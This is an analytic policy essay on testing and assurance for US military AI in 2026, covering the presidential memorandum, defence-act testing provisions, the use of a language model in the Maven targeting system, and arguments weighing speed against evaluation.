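The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, makes "assurance" one of four pillars for AI in national security, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum whose accompanying framework had required risk assessments and testing for high-impact uses.

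Most of the detail was to come later. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must now review it every year. There was no public sign of the new version by early December. Officials also had 120 days, until 3 October, to send standard testing methods to the White House, which may keep them classified.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticise the memorandum for requiring agencies to deploy new models within a month. This is mistaken, because the memorandum calls only for "rapid onboarding" and the 30-day deadline comes from the January strategy. They also object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it, which is partly right. The memorandum directs named officials to write an assurance strategy and testing methods, but assigns nobody to test each system. It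 also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help testers a good deal, because a supplier could no longer replace the model on its servers unannounced, and testers would at least know which version they had tested.

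### What Congress has required

The defence act for fiscal 2026 has some provisions that favour speed and others that favour checking. Kraus reports that Section 218 creates an alternative testing pathway for new software programmes to "enhance agility". Section 1533 orders a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing procedures, security and ethical principles.

The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028. A programme that started with a new model in January 2026 and replaced it every two months would be on its thirteenth when the assessments were due. A "major" system also has at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool with 200 specialist users would not qualify, though a personnel chatbot easily would. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have few users,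 and that the act leaves their assessment unclear.

The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's review into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. Meanwhile, Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. Congress could reject the cut, but with a third of its money the office could hardly take on a new class of systems that need retesting after every update.

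The House Armed Services Committee considered a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The final bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was not yet law when it was released on 8 December. It has sections on deputy directors for DOT&E, the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, a test repository, regional test hubs, and changes to the alternative testing pathway.

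### A language model in the Maven targeting system

The Maven Smart System, which is already in use, is the hardest system to fit into the four approvals. It combines imagery and intelligence for people who plan strikes. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, it also gave them access to Claude, a general-purpose language model that can respond to almost any written request.

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That goes further than the New York Times's account, in which Claude identified points of interest but did not directly create targets. The difference matters for approval because a tool that proposes targets needs more evidence than one that helps an analyst search old reports.

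The vehicle recogniser only chooses a label from a fixed list. A language model can summarise reports, translate intercepted messages, rank targets and draft orders, and good results on one task are weak evidence that it will do well on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The 2025 benchmark tested older models that had no military database to consult, so the figures don't describe Maven. The wide range is still a reason to test each task separately.

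Suppose testers choose 20 tasks and want to show, with 95% confidence, that the model gets each wrong less than 1% of the time. The model must answer at least 300 cases per task without an error, or 6,000 in all. If an expert takes five minutes to grade each written answer, the grading takes 500 hours. Five experts could finish in two and a half weeks, which fits within 30 days if the cases are ready beforehand.

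The next difficulty is how often new versions appear. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company releases a new model every two months, one will arrive about every seven and a half days. Grading them all on a single set of 20 tasks would take about 12 experts working full time. The department is large enough to employ them, so the 30-day target does not by itself rule out serious testing. It would also need secret test cases and someone with the authority to reject a model. Kane and Chaudhry find that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match the longer list of suppliers.

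The operating domain is even harder to define. For the recogniser, it consists of heights, seasons and types of vehicle. Nobody has a similar list for written requests, which may concern any place, in any language, with any mixture of old and new records. The presidential memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", but someone has to specify them. Engineers can do so by using the software around the model to restrict what it does. They might let it only summarise the records on one site, with a link from every sentence to a dated source. Testers can then check whether the sources support the sentences, and ordinary software can reject records that are too old. A ranking of 1,000 targets is much harder to test because there is no agreed correct order to compare it with.

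Most of the formal approvals do not clearly apply to a tool like Maven. It releases no weapon, so it does not obviously need senior review under Directive 3000.09. The American testing manual does not cover generative AI, and the security authorisation concerns the computers around the model. Article 36 covers a "means or method of warfare", which could include targeting software, but states disagree about how broadly to read the phrase. The commander is therefore left to accept the risk with little of the evidence that the other three decisions should have supplied.

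The usual safeguard is to have people approve every strike, but how much protection this gives depends on their time and sources. One officer checking all 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each, enough to open a recent image but not to investigate a disputed building. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that people are more likely to defer to recommendations that are fluent and give precise coordinates.

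CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but a loose definition could also cover maps and spreadsheets. A narrower rule would require review only for software that proposes or ranks objects for attack. Under that rule, Claude would need review if the Washington Post's account is right, but perhaps not if the New York Times's is.

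### The argument for speed: delay costs lives

Defenders of the January strategy argue that the Pentagon should field AI sooner, with fewer checks beforehand, because delay leads to deaths, opponents will not wait, and use in the field is the best test. On the first point, the Department of War writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The premise that delay can do harm is true of many systems, and British officials accept it too. The ministry's report on its senior officers warns against using systems too soon, while they are unsafe, and also "too late". Suppose one convoy a week has a tank ahead, and scouts detect 60% of these tanks. On average, 0.4 convoys a week drive on without warning. If a drone flying ahead of the scouts would catch nearly all the tanks they miss, holding it back for a ten-week test would leave about four convoys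 without a warning they could have had.

The comparison changes if the army uses the drone to replace the scouts. An untested drone that misses half of all tanks would leave 0.5 convoys a week unwarned, more than before. If the scouts stay and the two miss tanks independently, the figure falls to 0.2, so even this poor drone helps. The premise therefore supports early fielding of a system that adds to existing safeguards, but it gives much weaker support for fielding one that removes them.

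The argument is also weaker when mistakes harm other people. Defenders can answer that slower methods kill civilians too, and the memorandum asserts that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them. This may be right, but it is a statement of policy, not evidence. Evidence would be the rate of wrongful strikes per 1,000 targets with and without the software, which the Pentagon has not published for the Iran campaign. It has published the pace of the campaign, 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, but this doesn't show how many strikes hit what the planners intended.

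### Opponents will not wait

An enemy that changes its camouflage every month can make a three-month test of a drone worthless, because the evidence goes out of date while testers collect it, and the drone gains approval against camouflage the enemy no longer uses. Critics who say testing is always worth the wait have no good answer to this problem.

Tests therefore need to be faster. Testers can complete 300 passes within a week if vehicles, crews and a range are standing by. An army in a race would want more of these resources, so the proposed cut to DOT&E is hard to reconcile with the strategy's own reasoning.

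The 30-day target is also tied to the wrong event, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model to the public, whether or not an enemy has changed anything. Supporters of the target are probably right that newer models are generally better, that opponents can buy or copy similar ones, and that a force with year-old models will generally fall behind. But a model that is better on average can still make new errors on particular tasks, and a commander who depends on one of those tasks may be safer with last month's model for another few weeks.

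Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of many barriers, but they argue that a military gains the advantage by spreading a capability most widely through its forces, not by fielding the newest version first. They say operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it, so a rushed evaluation can slow adoption. This is plausible, though they offer no measurements from units that received models early.

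### Use in the field is the best test

Under the strategy, the department will measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators "within days not years". Laboratory tests miss a great deal. The Air Force targeting program that was right only about a quarter of the time had done well on familiar data. A few days with real crews and an unfamiliar sensor might have revealed its poor accuracy.

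However, operators can report only the errors they notice, which are mostly false alerts and seldom missed tanks. An analyst who strikes the wrong building may not find out for months, if at all. The strategy's measures are deployment speed, usage and "mission impact". A popular tool that gives wrong answers with high confidence could do well on the first two.

Errors also accumulate before the feedback arrives. If a tool proposes 1,000 targets on the first day and 1% are wrong, the list contains ten wrong targets before anyone has reported an error. Human planners also make errors in war before they can learn from them, as the tool's defenders can point out, but every user of the tool may get the same wrong answer on the same day, as with a fleet of identical recognisers.

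Exercises avoid most of these problems, and nobody fires at civilian vehicles in them. The strategy called for initial demonstrations of its seven priority projects with real users within six months, by 9 July. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the deadline and had made no statement on the projects' status by mid-August. The public evidence for learning in the field therefore still consisted mostly of a plan, though this does not show that the projects failed or that any waived test led to an accident.

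Combat use counts as a test only if someone records which version of the model made each recommendation, what the operator decided and what the weapon hit. Someone must also set in advance the error rate at which the army will stop using the tool. The Senate committee's draft would require records of how systems select targets, and its incident repository could collect the failures. Neither measure would delay deployment by more than the time needed to turn on recording.
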